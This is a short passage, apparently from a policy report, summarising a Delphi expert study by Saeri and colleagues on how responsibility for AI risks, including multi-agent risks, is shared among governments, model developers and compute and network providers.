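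Responsibility is less clear when the parties share the work. The Delphi experts gave most responsibility for AI risks in general to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues warn that if responsibility is shared too widely, nobody may end up responsible. For multi-agent risks, the experts disagreed about the responsibility of companies that provide computing and network services. One expert wanted these companies to require proof of identity for sensitive requests, since much of the traffic between agents and their tools passes through them. Saeri and colleagues think more data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how far responsibility should extend to companies that carry the traffic but don't run the agents.
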